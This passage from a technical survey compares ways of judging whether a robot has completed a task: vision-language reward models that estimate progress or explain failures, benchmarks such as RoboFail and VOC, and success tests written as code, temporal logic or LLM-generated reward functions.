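| Imitation only | 81.5 | 81.3 | 67.3 | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.7 | 79.9 | 52.1 | 63.0 |
| Both (PRIMO R1) | 88.5 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 67.0 |

The RoboFail column is the best evidence in this table for reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate written reasoning made it perform worse than it had before any training, and training it with rewards then raised its performance above where it started. Liu and colleagues think the model trained by imitation had learned the form of the example reasoning without learning to apply it to new scenes. They cite earlier work in which supervised training led to memorization and reinforcement learning led to generalization.

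The humanoid results fit that pattern less well. On a robot absent from the training data, imitation alone raised the score by 19 points and reinforcement learning alone by only 4. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised it another 5. The two stages seem to complement each other, with most of the gain on the new robot coming from imitation.

PRIMO R1's average error in estimating progress was 15.5 points, compared with 20.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 23.8 for a Qwen2.5-VL model about ten times its size. Its advantage was especially clear in the last fifth of a task, where the other models' errors rose sharply. At that stage, a judge has to tell a held cup from a released one. On the humanoid, however, PRIMO R1's error was 21.4 points, compared with 15.8 for ProgressLM, a specialised model that, unlike PRIMO R1, receives a reference demonstration of the task.

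The test of the still pictures was less conclusive. With video alone, the average error was 36.6 points. Adding the latest picture reduced it to 31.0, and adding the first picture as well gave 31.4. The first picture reduced the error on the long household tasks but increased it on the AgiBot recordings. These errors are all about twice the complete model's, so the ranking might be different after full training.

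PRIMO R1's 67 percent on RoboFail matched Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and exceeded OpenAI's GPT-4o at 63 percent and o1 at 61 percent. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how PRIMO R1 compares with current ones. The test also has only 100 questions, so a score of 67 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the lead over o1 is six questions. NVIDIA's researchers picked the questions for difficulty, and some are about whether an action is physically possible instead of whether the robot finished its task.

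The model's explicit plan can also mislead it. Liang and colleagues note in their survey of judges that a wrong list of steps produces smoothly rising scores for the wrong procedure. A judge that mistakenly plans to put the blue cup on the plate could describe each movement accurately and still pass the wrong attempt.

### SOLE-R1 and robots that start from nothing

To train a robot, a judge has to produce useful scores throughout an attempt, even when the robot does something no demonstrator would do. *SOLE-R1* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model for this purpose. At each time step, the judge receives the goal, the first frame, some recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes what has changed and whether the change helped, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. Some training examples left out the previous estimate so that the judge could not just continue its earlier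 scores.

Most of the work went into making suitable reasoning examples. In simulation, the team took successful demonstrations and inserted short bursts of random movement, after which the robot either stopped or returned to the task. The simulator gives exact positions, so a program can compute progress from two distances. One is between the gripper and the object, $d_t^{\text{grip}}$, and the other is between the object and its goal, $d_t^{\text{goal}}$:

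$$y_t = (1-\beta)\, d_t^{\text{grip}} + \beta\, d_t^{\text{goal}}, \qquad v_t = \frac{\max(y) - y_t}{\max(y) - \min(y)}$$

The weight $\beta$ depends on the task and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in GRPO. Progress $v_t$ is 1 when the combined distance is at its smallest in the attempt and 0 when it is at its largest. If the gripper moves closer to the cup while the cup stays still, a template produces a sentence describing this, and a vision-language model then varies the wording.

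Real recordings lack exact positions, so the team used time as a substitute for progress. As in Robometer's training, they also played short stretches backwards to get examples of falling progress. A vision-language model wrote the reasoning for these videos after receiving the correct progress value, so its explanations may sound right without showing how to find the answer.

In total, the team made 1.2 million reasoning examples from about 41,000 videos and added general exercises about space and time, such as spotting the difference between two pictures. After imitation, the judge trained with GRPO. The accuracy part of its reward falls exponentially with the error:

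$$r_{\text{acc}} = \alpha\, e^{-|\hat{p}-p|/\tau}$$

Here $p$ is the correct score and $\hat{p}$ is the judge's estimate, while $\alpha$ sets the maximum reward and $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If $\tau$ were 20, an error of 20 points would reduce this reward by 63 percent. PRIMO R1's linear rule takes away only 20 percent for the same error, so SOLE-R1's rule can penalize imprecise estimates much more heavily.

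The team then let robots learn from these scores alone. Each policy began with random movements and had no demonstrations, success labels or adjustments for the task. The 40 tasks, all new to the judge, included opening a window, sliding a puck into a net and, on a real arm, inserting a pipe. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50 percent on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

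Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success except in one of the simulators. Robometer did succeed in its own robot trials, but the policy in those trials could already move towards objects. A policy that starts out acting randomly may need thousands of attempts before it comes near success, so it depends much more on the judge detecting small improvements. In the one test where SOLE-R1 steered a pretrained policy, with an ambiguous instruction and a cluttered scene, success rose only from 2 percent to a median of 12 percent.

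The effect of reinforcement learning on the judge is clearer here than for PRIMO R1, because the team measured what robots learned. A judge trained by imitation alone already supported learning on many tasks. Adding GRPO, with the same base model and examples, consistently raised success rates across the simulators and the real arm.

### Task completion as a multiple-choice question

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* applied reinforcement learning directly to verdicts, along with other kinds of questions about the physical world. The imitation stage used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that cannot process images and so worked from written descriptions of the robot videos. If a description left out that the gripper was still closed, the example reasoning could not include that detail either.

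In the reinforcement learning stage, the model gave nine answers to each question. Of the robot recordings used, only the RoboVQA collection included questions about whether a task was complete. Its 252 questions also covered what the robot could do and what it should do next. Training ran for 500 rounds of 128 questions, drawn equally from all nine sources, so the model saw each RoboVQA question about 28 times.

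| Test (7-billion-parameter model, 2025) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboVQA: was the task done, or is it possible? | 82.5 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| RoboFail: harder questions of the same kinds | 57.6 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| BridgeData V2: what will the robot do next? | 38.0 | 58.8 | 73.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped far more with predicting the next action than with judging completion. On RoboFail, it raised accuracy by two percentage points. This may be partly because there were few training questions about completion. NVIDIA's researchers also describe many RoboFail questions as depending on close observation, which longer reasoning may not improve.

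PRIMO R1 started from the same base model and answered the same 100 RoboFail questions. Liu and colleagues attribute its higher score to training on progress. They report a 7-point lead over the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model, but they use the version of Cosmos from before its reinforcement learning. The lead over the finished model is 5 points, which is too small on 100 questions to establish that progress is the better thing to train on.

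NVIDIA's general training did not always carry over to detecting failures. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cosmos-Reason1 was right in 32 to 51 percent of cases on four collections of robot attempts, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may explain part of the shortfall.

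### Models that explain failures

Some researchers had already trained models without reinforcement learning to describe failures in words. For *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that takes a successful simulated attempt and spoils it in one of seven ways. For example, the gripper might fail to close, let the object slip, reach the wrong position or pick up the wrong object. The simulator's test confirms that the attempt failed, and because the program caused the failure, it can also supply the explanation. This gave them about 49,000 examples from 79 tasks, which they mixed with general questions about pictures so that the model would keep its broader abilities.

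AHA gives its yes-or-no verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't help it reach the verdict. The explanations were meant for other programs. When Duan and colleagues passed them to systems that write reward code, plan tasks or check subtasks, average success was 21.4 percentage points higher than with GPT-4 models in the same role.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reversed the order, so the model reasons before it answers. Guardian checks plans as well as attempts. It can reject a plan that puts a cup in a drawer without first opening it, and after each subtask it compares pictures from before and after the movement. The researchers made more than 36,000 examples from simulated and real recordings, half of them failures. To create the failures, they altered the robot's actions in simulation. For real recordings, they changed the instruction or replaced the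 final picture with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing.

A larger vision-language model then wrote the reasoning, about 118 tokens per example. It received the objects' positions, the robot's state and the reason for the failure. Guardian, which has 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce this reasoning and the verdict by supervised training alone.

Guardian was 77 to 86 percent accurate on execution failures in three real-robot collections it had not trained on. Cosmos-Reason2, the successor to Cosmos-Reason1, scored 59 to 78 percent, and 65 to 82 percent after further training on Guardian's examples. One of the collections is also called RoboFail, but Pacaud and colleagues used 183 examples from it instead of NVIDIA's 100 difficult questions, so Guardian's 86 percent there and PRIMO R1's 67 percent come from different tests.

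Qi and colleagues addressed a shortage of explanations. A warehouse can take millions of success and failure labels from its system logs, but people have to provide the explanations. Their model, ARMOR, has separate outputs for the two, with a small classifier giving the verdict and the language model writing the explanation. ARMOR then receives both in its next prompt, together with the video, and revises them over several rounds.

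ARMOR trains its model on the model's own earlier answers, using labels to correct them after each round. This resembles reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own output, but it learns from direct corrections rather than a reward. When no labels are available, ARMOR produces three series of revisions and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

### What happens without the written reasoning

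If writing out its reasoning helps a judge check the task, stopping it from doing so should make its verdicts worse. PRIMO R1's comparisons and NVIDIA's comparison before and after reinforcement learning don't test this, because every trained version in them writes out its reasoning. The gains could come from the training examples or the rewards alone.

*SOLE-R1* also tests a version trained to give only a score. Robots learned less from it across the tasks. Its scores stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped late, and it often responded too little to small but important events such as the fingers closing on an object. A robot that starts from random movements therefore gets no reward for many real improvements.

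However, in this experiment the judge learned to distinguish "nearly there" from "done" mainly from examples of failure, not from writing out its reasoning. The version without written reasoning failed mostly by giving too weak a signal. Robots were much more likely to exploit the judge when the team kept the reasoning but removed the simulated failures from its training data, leaving only successful attempts and reversed video. That judge wrote out its reasoning at every step but still gave inflated scores to a gripper hovering near its target. Removing the general exercises about space and time also made exploitation more common.

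Guardian provides the cleanest comparison of verdicts, because Pacaud and colleagues trained the same model on the same examples in three ways. The first version was trained without reasoning. The second was trained both with and without reasoning, then answered directly in the test. The third always reasoned before answering.

| Reasoning in training | Reasoning in the test | Accuracy on attempts | Accuracy on plans | Time per answer |
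|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% | 78% | 0.68 s |
| Sometimes | No | 81% | 83% | 0.68 s |
| Always | Always | 83% | 84% | 4.3 s |

Reasoning improved accuracy on both tasks, but much of the gain remained when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy on plans rose six points, five of which came from training with reasoning. Accuracy on attempts, which are closer to the question of whether a robot has succeeded, rose three points, and two of those required the model to write out its reasoning during the test, which took six times as long. Accuracy on attempts rose more, from 74 to 83 percent, when Pacaud and colleagues gave the model the camera views as separate images instead of combining them in a grid.

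They also tested the judges on a real robot arm that could retry after a failure. Over 120 trials, half of them with a person moving or swapping objects, the robot succeeded 43 times without a judge, 74 times with the version of Guardian that doesn't reason, and 82 times with the version that does. A trained judge clearly helped, but the eight extra successes with reasoning could be due to chance. They may also have come from better advice rather than more accurate verdicts, since the robot's planner received the written reasoning along with the verdict.

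Qi and colleagues tested ARMOR on 300 simulated attempts and used a language model to score how well its explanations matched the correct ones. The version with two outputs but no revision judged 89.7 percent of attempts correctly and scored 0.46 for its explanations. The complete model reached 91.7 percent and 0.72, so its explanations were far better, but it judged only about six more attempts correctly. Giving the verdict its own output had improved accuracy much more, since ordinary supervised training with a single text output had reached only 72.6 percent.

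Both versions in this comparison learned to write explanations, so it doesn't test judging without them. But it suggests that a model can judge well while explaining badly. Qi and colleagues observed that ARMOR usually corrected its explanation to fit the verdict, whereas the case for reasoning assumes that the verdict follows from the explanation. In one warehouse recording, a book lost its cover as the robot picked it up. ARMOR correctly judged the attempt a failure in every round, but it first blamed a collision, then a wrong destination, and never mentioned the cover. A planner that relied on the final explanation would change where the robot puts the next book but not the grip that damaged the first one.

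## The case for measuring progress instead of success

PRIMO R1 and SOLE-R1 estimate progress instead of answering yes or no, which can be useful whether or not a judge writes out its reasoning. If a robot makes 200 small movements and the judge answers "no", that answer doesn't show which movements were good. If every early attempt fails, all of them get the same reward. A progress score gives more credit to an attempt that lifted the red cup than to one that never touched it.

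Progress labels also take little work to produce, because later frames of a successful recording are usually nearer the goal. Robometer and SOLE-R1 both learned partly from such labels. In *ProgVLA*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to predict labels based purely on elapsed time, and the predictions influenced how strongly the policy imitated each demonstrated action. Without any extra labelling, this progress training raised the policy's success rate on 40 simulated tasks by a modest 2.3 percentage points, to 91.1 percent.

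### Generative Value Learning: scoring shuffled frames

When a vision-language model receives a video and has to give a completion percentage for every frame, the percentages tend to rise steadily whatever the robot does. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, suspect that this comes from training on videos in their normal order. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), hides the order:

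1. Reduce the recording to 30 frames.
2. Show the model the first frame as a reference point, and shuffle the others.
3. Ask for the completion percentage of each frame in turn, so that the model can take its earlier answers into account.
4. Put the scores back in the original order.

The prompt has to identify the first frame because many videos are just as plausible backwards. When reversed, a video of a cup moving from the table to the plate shows it moving from the plate to the table. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also includes a warning that the robot's skill is unknown and an instruction to give a negative percentage if a frame is worse than the starting scene. GVL involves no training, and Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro unmodified.

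To test GVL on many robots without labelling anything, they introduced value-order correlation (VOC). It is the rank correlation between the scores $v_1,\dots,v_T$ and the order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank-correlation}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big)$$

Scores of 0, 20, 30 and 100 for four successive frames give a VOC of 1. If the middle two scores are swapped, the VOC falls to 0.8. Random scores give a VOC of about 0 on average.

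The main objection to the evidence for progress judges is that VOC rewards scores that rise steadily over time, which a judge can produce without using the video. In their November 2026 study, Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and returns the share of time that has passed. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than any of the 27 judges they tested, but it detected no setbacks. Its final score is the same for every attempt, so it doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

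Shuffling the frames gives GVL some protection, because the model can no longer tell from their order when each one occurred. On a successful attempt, it can still recover the order from the position of the cup. It often can't do so on a failed attempt, where the movements are repeated and aimless, so a low VOC becomes a sign of failure. Ma and colleagues tested this on six simulated two-armed tasks with a policy that succeeded about half the time. They counted an attempt as a success if its VOC was above 0.5, which was correct in 71 percent of cases, or 75 percent when the prompt included one worked example. When they asked the same model directly whether the robot had succeeded, its answer was correct in 62 percent of cases. When they left the frames in order, successes and failures had nearly the same VOC.

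GVL was less reliable on harder recordings. Across 250 real two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median VOC was only 0.12, though giving GVL one worked example raised it to 0.37. Ma and colleagues then used GVL to give more weight to demonstrated actions that seemed to bring progress. Over ten trials per task, the resulting policies beat ordinary imitation on four of seven real tasks, matched it on one and did worse on two. The two tasks where they did worse had the lowest VOC, and the overhead camera showed too little detail in both. So VOC helped predict where the scores would be useful, at least for a judge that couldn't rely on frame order. VOC is less suitable for tasks like stirring or wiping, where frames from different moments look alike.

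### TOPReward: reading a probability

GVL works much better with Gemini than with open models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open models understand the videos well enough but are bad at expressing progress as a number. Their method never asks for one. The model receives the video up to time $t$ and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and has to decide whether the statement is true. A program then reads the probability $p$ that the model's next token will be "True":

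$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Suppose this probability is 0.01 while the gripper reaches for the red cup, 0.1 when it lifts the cup and 0.5 when the cup stands on the plate. The scores are then −4.6, −2.3 and −0.7. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest in each attempt becomes 0 and the highest about 1. This makes the curve easier to read, but even a hopeless attempt now reaches a score near 1 at some point. Comparing attempts therefore requires the raw scores.

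On 497 successful recordings of 113 real tasks, TOPReward reached a VOC of 0.94 with the open model Qwen3-VL 8B. GVL reached 0.32 with the same model, and Robometer's progress output reached 0.86. A score based only on elapsed time would beat all three without depending on the instruction, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the scores depended on it. For 150 successful recordings, the average raw score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with the wrong one, which correspond to probabilities of about 19 and 0.6 percent.

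TOPReward also separated 150 successes from 129 failures with an AUROC of 0.94, or 0.97 with a larger Qwen model, compared with 0.93 for Robometer's success output. This is only partly evidence for measuring progress, because half of the score came from the rise in the model's confidence over the attempt and the other half came from a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video.

The method is sensitive to how the prompt is formatted. Wrapping the same question in the markers that chat models normally expect reduced Qwen's VOC from 0.95 to 0.50. Still, the scores helped when Chen and colleagues used them to weight demonstrations for six tasks on a real robot arm. The resulting policies completed 68 percent of the required subtasks, compared with 48 percent for plain imitation of the same demonstrations.

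### Steps-to-go: counting what remains

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) measure progress by how many steps the robot still needs. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on recorded demonstrations to choose the next action and predict the number of steps left. One copy then continues to learn as the policy, while a frozen copy measures its progress.

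The judge gives a probability to each possible number of steps, and $d(o_t, g)$ is the average of this prediction for the current observation $o_t$ and goal $g$. Each movement earns the reduction in that number:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

The attempt counts as a success once $d$ falls to a small threshold. Here is an invented attempt at the red-cup task with a threshold of 2:

| Situation | Predicted steps left | Reward for the next movement |
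|---|---|---|
| Gripper near the cup | 12 | +4 |
| Cup in the gripper | 8 | +5 |
| Cup above the plate | 3 | −12 |
| Cup back on the table after a fall | 15 | +6 |
| Cup in the gripper again | 9 | +5 |
| Cup above the plate | 4 | +3 |
| Cup on the plate | 1 | None, because the attempt ends as a success |

The learning algorithm adds up the rewards that follow each movement, multiplying each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. The movement that dropped the cup gets −12 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.729 × 3, or about −0.4, so it becomes slightly less likely. The movement that picked the cup up again gets 6 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 3, or about 12.9, so it becomes much more likely. If the only reward were a final yes or no, both movements would have shared the credit for the success.

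The judge's prediction of the steps remaining can rise, even though the labels in every training recording count down by one at each step, because the judge learns an average over many recordings. Most demonstrators who held the cup above the plate were nearly finished, while those who had just dropped it needed many more steps. The judge also works only from the current images and at most the previous frame, so it can't count frames. It needs examples of mistakes followed by recovery. In one simulated task, where a two-armed robot puts a peg into a socket, the demonstrations allowed time for such recoveries. The trained judge raised its estimate when the robot dropped the peg, and its prediction became less certain as soon as the socket began to slip.

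Ghasemipour and colleagues then let real robots practise pushing one block to another on a table. Their success rate rose from about 62 percent to about 87 percent in around 20 hours, while one person watched three or four robots and reset them when needed. The robots next practised with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when pushed and had never appeared in the training data. After about eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from 63 to 85 percent.

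This is some of the most direct evidence for the progress view, because the same model supplied the rewards and decided when an attempt had succeeded. The threshold on steps was also much more reliable than training the model to answer whether the task was done. But in the peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the simulator had to add a bonus for real success. Success rates could also fall if training continued too long.

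### Robo-Dopamine: comparing before and after

A judge can also look at two moments and estimate how much closer the second is to the goal. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge on about 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulators and people. Annotators marked the end of each subtask, and the researchers gave every subtask an equal share of the total progress, so a slow movement doesn't count for more than a quick one. The judge receives the task description, pictures of the start and the goal, and pictures of the two moments, usually from several cameras.

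The answer, which they call a hop, compares a gain with the distance still to go and a loss with the distance already covered. If $\Phi$ is progress from 0 to 1, the hop from moment $p$ to moment $q$ is

$$H(p,q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{1-\Phi_p} & \text{if } q \text{ is nearer the goal} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if } q \text{ is further away} \end{cases}$$

Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining progress, so the hop is 0.5. If the robot then drops the cup and progress falls to 0.2, it has lost three quarters of its progress, so the hop is −0.75. Chaining hops keeps the progress estimate between 0 and 1, but small errors build up over a long attempt. The method therefore averages the chained estimate with two others, which come from comparing the current moment directly with the start and with the goal.

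Tan and colleagues also noticed a problem with rewarding each increase in progress. Suppose progress is 0.9 when the gripper is holding the cup above the plate, but at an angle that keeps it from putting the cup down. To finish, the robot must put the cup back on the table and grip it again, so progress falls to 0.5, stays there for two movements and then rises to 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, this earns −0.4 + 0.729 × 0.5, or about −0.04. The robot learns to hover above the plate instead, because hovering earns 0.

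Their solution applies the discount $\gamma$ inside the reward and adds a separate reward for success:

$$r_t = r_{\text{success}} + \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

Over a long enough attempt, the progress terms now add up to −0.9 whether the robot hovers or finishes. Finishing is better because only finishing earns the success reward, worth about 0.73 after discounting. This is a known technique called potential-based reward shaping. On three real tasks, removing it cut average success from 85 to 41 percent, and robots got stuck in states that were nearly good enough.

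The steps-to-go reward has the same uncorrected form. Ghasemipour and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the robot in situations that the demonstrators handled well, and their robots did improve. The uncorrected form might also help explain why success fell when training went on too long, though they don't settle on a cause.

The correction can't guarantee that the success reward is right. Robo-Dopamine gives that reward when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the judge estimates progress at 0.96 while the cup is still in the gripper, the robot gets the full reward for hovering.

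Tan and colleagues tested the judge on 180 real attempts at stacking, folding and clearing a table. It classified 92.8 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 83.9 percent for GPT-5, but with a single camera it was no better than GPT-5. After one human demonstration of each task to adapt the judge, robots that learned from its scores averaged 95 percent success on eight real tasks. A method that used only success rewards reached 68 percent, but it also used a different learning algorithm. In simulation, the two kinds of reward led to almost the same final success, 81 and 80 percent, but robots trained with progress rewards needed about 30 percent fewer attempts to get close to it.

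### Can these judges detect setbacks?

Liang and colleagues ran several of these judges on new recordings of real robots, with labels that fall when the robot loses progress. The table's second column is similar to VOC but uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. The third is Kendall's tau between final scores and how much of the task the robot actually completed. The last is the F1 score for setbacks, which is high only if a judge detects most setbacks and raises few false alarms.

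| Judge, with one camera (November 2026) | Correlation with time | Ranking of final scores | Setbacks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

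None of them detects setbacks well. TOPReward caught about half of the setbacks, but only 11 percent of those it flagged were real. Its correlation with time was also far below the 0.94 in its own tests, perhaps because those tests used demonstrations collected by people, while these recordings came from policies acting on their own. Robo-Dopamine is at a disadvantage here because it is designed to use several cameras. A newer version with 4 billion parameters improved from 0.242 to 0.316 when given the extra views.

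The clock-only result is a decisive argument against relying on VOC alone, but it doesn't show that progress judges rely only on elapsed time. GVL shuffles the frames to hide their order, and Robo-Dopamine compares pictures. However, shuffling seems to help less with newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.240 for setbacks with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.305 with frames in order and 0.329 when it compared two frames at a time. The prompts also differed, so shuffling may not be the only reason for the lower score.

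Changing the labels is a more promising answer. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a judge on recordings in which people have marked when a robot had to try again. The judge learns that the situations just before the mistake and after the correction were both better than the one around the retry. As with Robometer's comparisons, nobody has to put a number on the progress. On four real tasks, the trained judge gave lower scores to harmful movements and higher scores to useful corrections.

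Other researchers train models on setbacks directly. Liang and colleagues describe World Value Models, which train on recordings with parts repeated or reversed and the labels adjusted to match, and DenseReward, which learns from simulated failures and recoveries. They also tested VLAC-Cut, a judge with 30 billion parameters that trained on failures, setbacks and recoveries. It scored 0.272 for setbacks, the best result among specialised judges with one camera but below GPT-6.1 Sol. It missed most cases in which a robot completed part of a task and then undid it. It also gave final scores typical of a success to at least half of the attempts in two groups of failures, those in which the robot performed the motions without effect and those in which it broke a condition of the task.

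## The case for success tests written as code or logic

A learned judge can miss a condition even when the instruction states it. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, describe a robot that had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three learned judges they tried, including GVL and Robo-Dopamine, kept raising their scores.

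A simulator registers every contact between objects, so one line of code could have caught this. Supporters of written tests prefer a rule to a neural network's score because people can read the rule, run it again on the same attempt and correct it.

### A goal predicate for the red cup

A goal predicate is a true-or-false test on the state of the scene, usually at the end of an attempt. Here is an invented first try for "put the red cup on the plate", where `s` is the state of the simulator and distances are in metres:

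```python
def success(s):
    return horizontal_distance(s.red_cup, s.plate) < 0.05
```

This version rejects the blue cup, because the red one is still elsewhere on the table. It accepts the other three endings. The held cup passes because the code ignores height, and the spilled glass passes because the code ignores the glass. A stricter version needs three more conditions:

```python
def success(s):
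    return (horizontal_distance(s.red_cup, s.plate) < 0.05
            and touching(s.red_cup, s.plate)
            and not touching(s.gripper, s.red_cup)
            and tilt_in_degrees(s.glass) < 10)
```

| Ending | Position only | With the contact conditions | With the glass condition too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup on the plate | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Red cup held above the plate | Pass | Fail | Fail |
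| Blue cup on the plate | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Red cup on the plate, glass knocked over | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Professional benchmarks contain the same mistake as the first version. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success tests of three collections of simulated robot tasks. One test checked whether the robot had placed an object on a stand. It required the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the grippers to have received the command to open. A computer mouse passed while the gripper still held it 21 cm above the stand.

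Once someone has written a predicate, running it takes almost no compute, so people can also use it to produce training data. Wan and colleagues describe MimicGen, which cuts a few human demonstrations into segments, adapts them to new object positions, runs thousands of the resulting attempts in simulation and keeps those that pass.

### Signal temporal logic

A test of the final state can miss mistakes made along the way. If a robot arm pushes a glass aside and later brushes it back, the scene looks fine at the end. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when, lets a program check the whole recording.

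It also gives a number instead of a yes or no. This satisfaction margin is positive if the attempt meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows how close the attempt came to the limit. Wan and colleagues use the requirement that the gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table. If it closes at height $h$, the margin is

$$\rho = 0.25 - h$$

Closing at 0.10 m gives +0.15, and closing at 0.30 m gives −0.05. Closing at 0.05 m gives +0.20, which is further from the limit but not necessarily better for the task.

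Longer requirements combine such margins. For "always", the program takes the smallest margin over the attempt, because one violation is enough to break the rule. For "eventually", it takes the largest, because meeting the condition once is enough. For "and", it takes the smaller of the two results. Suppose the red cup must eventually come within 0.05 m of the plate's centre, and the glass must always stay within 0.03 m of where it started. With $d_t$ for the cup's distance and $g_t$ for how far the glass has moved, the margin is

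$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_t\,(0.05 - d_t),\;\; \min_t\,(0.03 - g_t)\Big)$$

| Moment (invented attempt) | $d_t$ | $0.05 - d_t$ | $g_t$ | $0.03 - g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| The arm pushes the glass aside | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| The arm brushes the glass back | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| The cup reaches the plate | 0.02 | +0.03 | 0.01 | +0.02 |

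The cup's part of the requirement has a margin of +0.03 and the glass's part has −0.09, so the attempt fails with an overall margin of −0.09. A test that checked only the last row would have passed the attempt.

A graded margin partly addresses the complaint that a yes-or-no verdict gives a learning robot too little information. Wan and colleagues describe TGPO, which splits a formula into subgoals and permanent constraints and uses them to build a reward for every time step. Other researchers use the margin to warn of possible violations several steps ahead. A model predicts the robot's movement, and its errors on earlier recordings determine how much allowance to make. If 95 percent of those errors were below 0.08, the allowance is 0.08, and a predicted margin of +0.05 is too small to rule out a violation. This allowance is reliable only if the new attempts come from the same mix of situations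 as the recordings.

Logic can also rule out bad movements before the robot starts. In reachability-based trajectory design, a program computes in advance every state the robot could reach while following any plan from a given family, allowing for tracking errors. The robot then chooses only among plans that stay clear of the obstacles it senses. Each plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, so it can always stop safely if no new plan passes. *LEAP* (2026), a more recent example, describes the valid actions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The system picks one of these actions and verifies it before the robot moves. *LEAP* also has the system state what the verification covers, because a proof about the arm's movement does not cover a glass that the specification leaves out.

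### Language models that write the tests

Language models can now do much of the work of writing a separate test for each instruction. The best-known early example is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built to write rewards for simulated robots. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
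2. The system trains a policy with each one that runs and scores the policies with the environment's own measure of success.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, together with a summary of how each of its parts changed during training.
4. It writes 16 new versions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

For a robot hand that turns an object to a target position, GPT-4 began by rewarding the right rotation and fingertips close to the object. In later versions it made the rotation term steeper, changed the form of the distance term and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The total became

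$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{spin}}$$

On 24 of 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by human experts. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, so the comparison did not favour Eureka. But the benchmark already supplied a measure of success, and Eureka only searched for rewards that led to high scores on it. A new household instruction does not come with such a measure.

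Later systems rely less on a ready-made measure. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a system that divides the instruction into subtasks, writes candidate rewards, trains policies with them, and reviews videos of the attempts alongside a log of the reward for each subtask. The videos could reveal a policy that scores well by doing the wrong thing, but a person or program still has to judge them.

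Other programs check the robot while it works. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moving a pan with a lobster in it to the stove without losing the lobster. GPT-4o first lists the conditions that must hold during the movement, such as the pan staying level, and at the end, such as the pan being above the stove. A second model finds the relevant parts in the camera images and reduces them to a few 3D points, lines or surfaces. GPT-4o then writes a short program that takes the positions of these shapes and returns true or false, with a reason. One such program might stop the robot if the pan tilts by more than 15 degrees.

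From then on, a tracking model follows the points and the program does arithmetic on them. The robot doesn't have to wait for a large model to examine every frame, so it can stop when the pan tilts, before the lobster falls out. Zhou and colleagues report a 28.7 percent higher success rate and a 31.8 percent shorter execution time than earlier methods under severe disturbances. The list of conditions is the weak point. Wan and colleagues note that the system confirms that the generated code runs, but doesn't check it against what the task requires.

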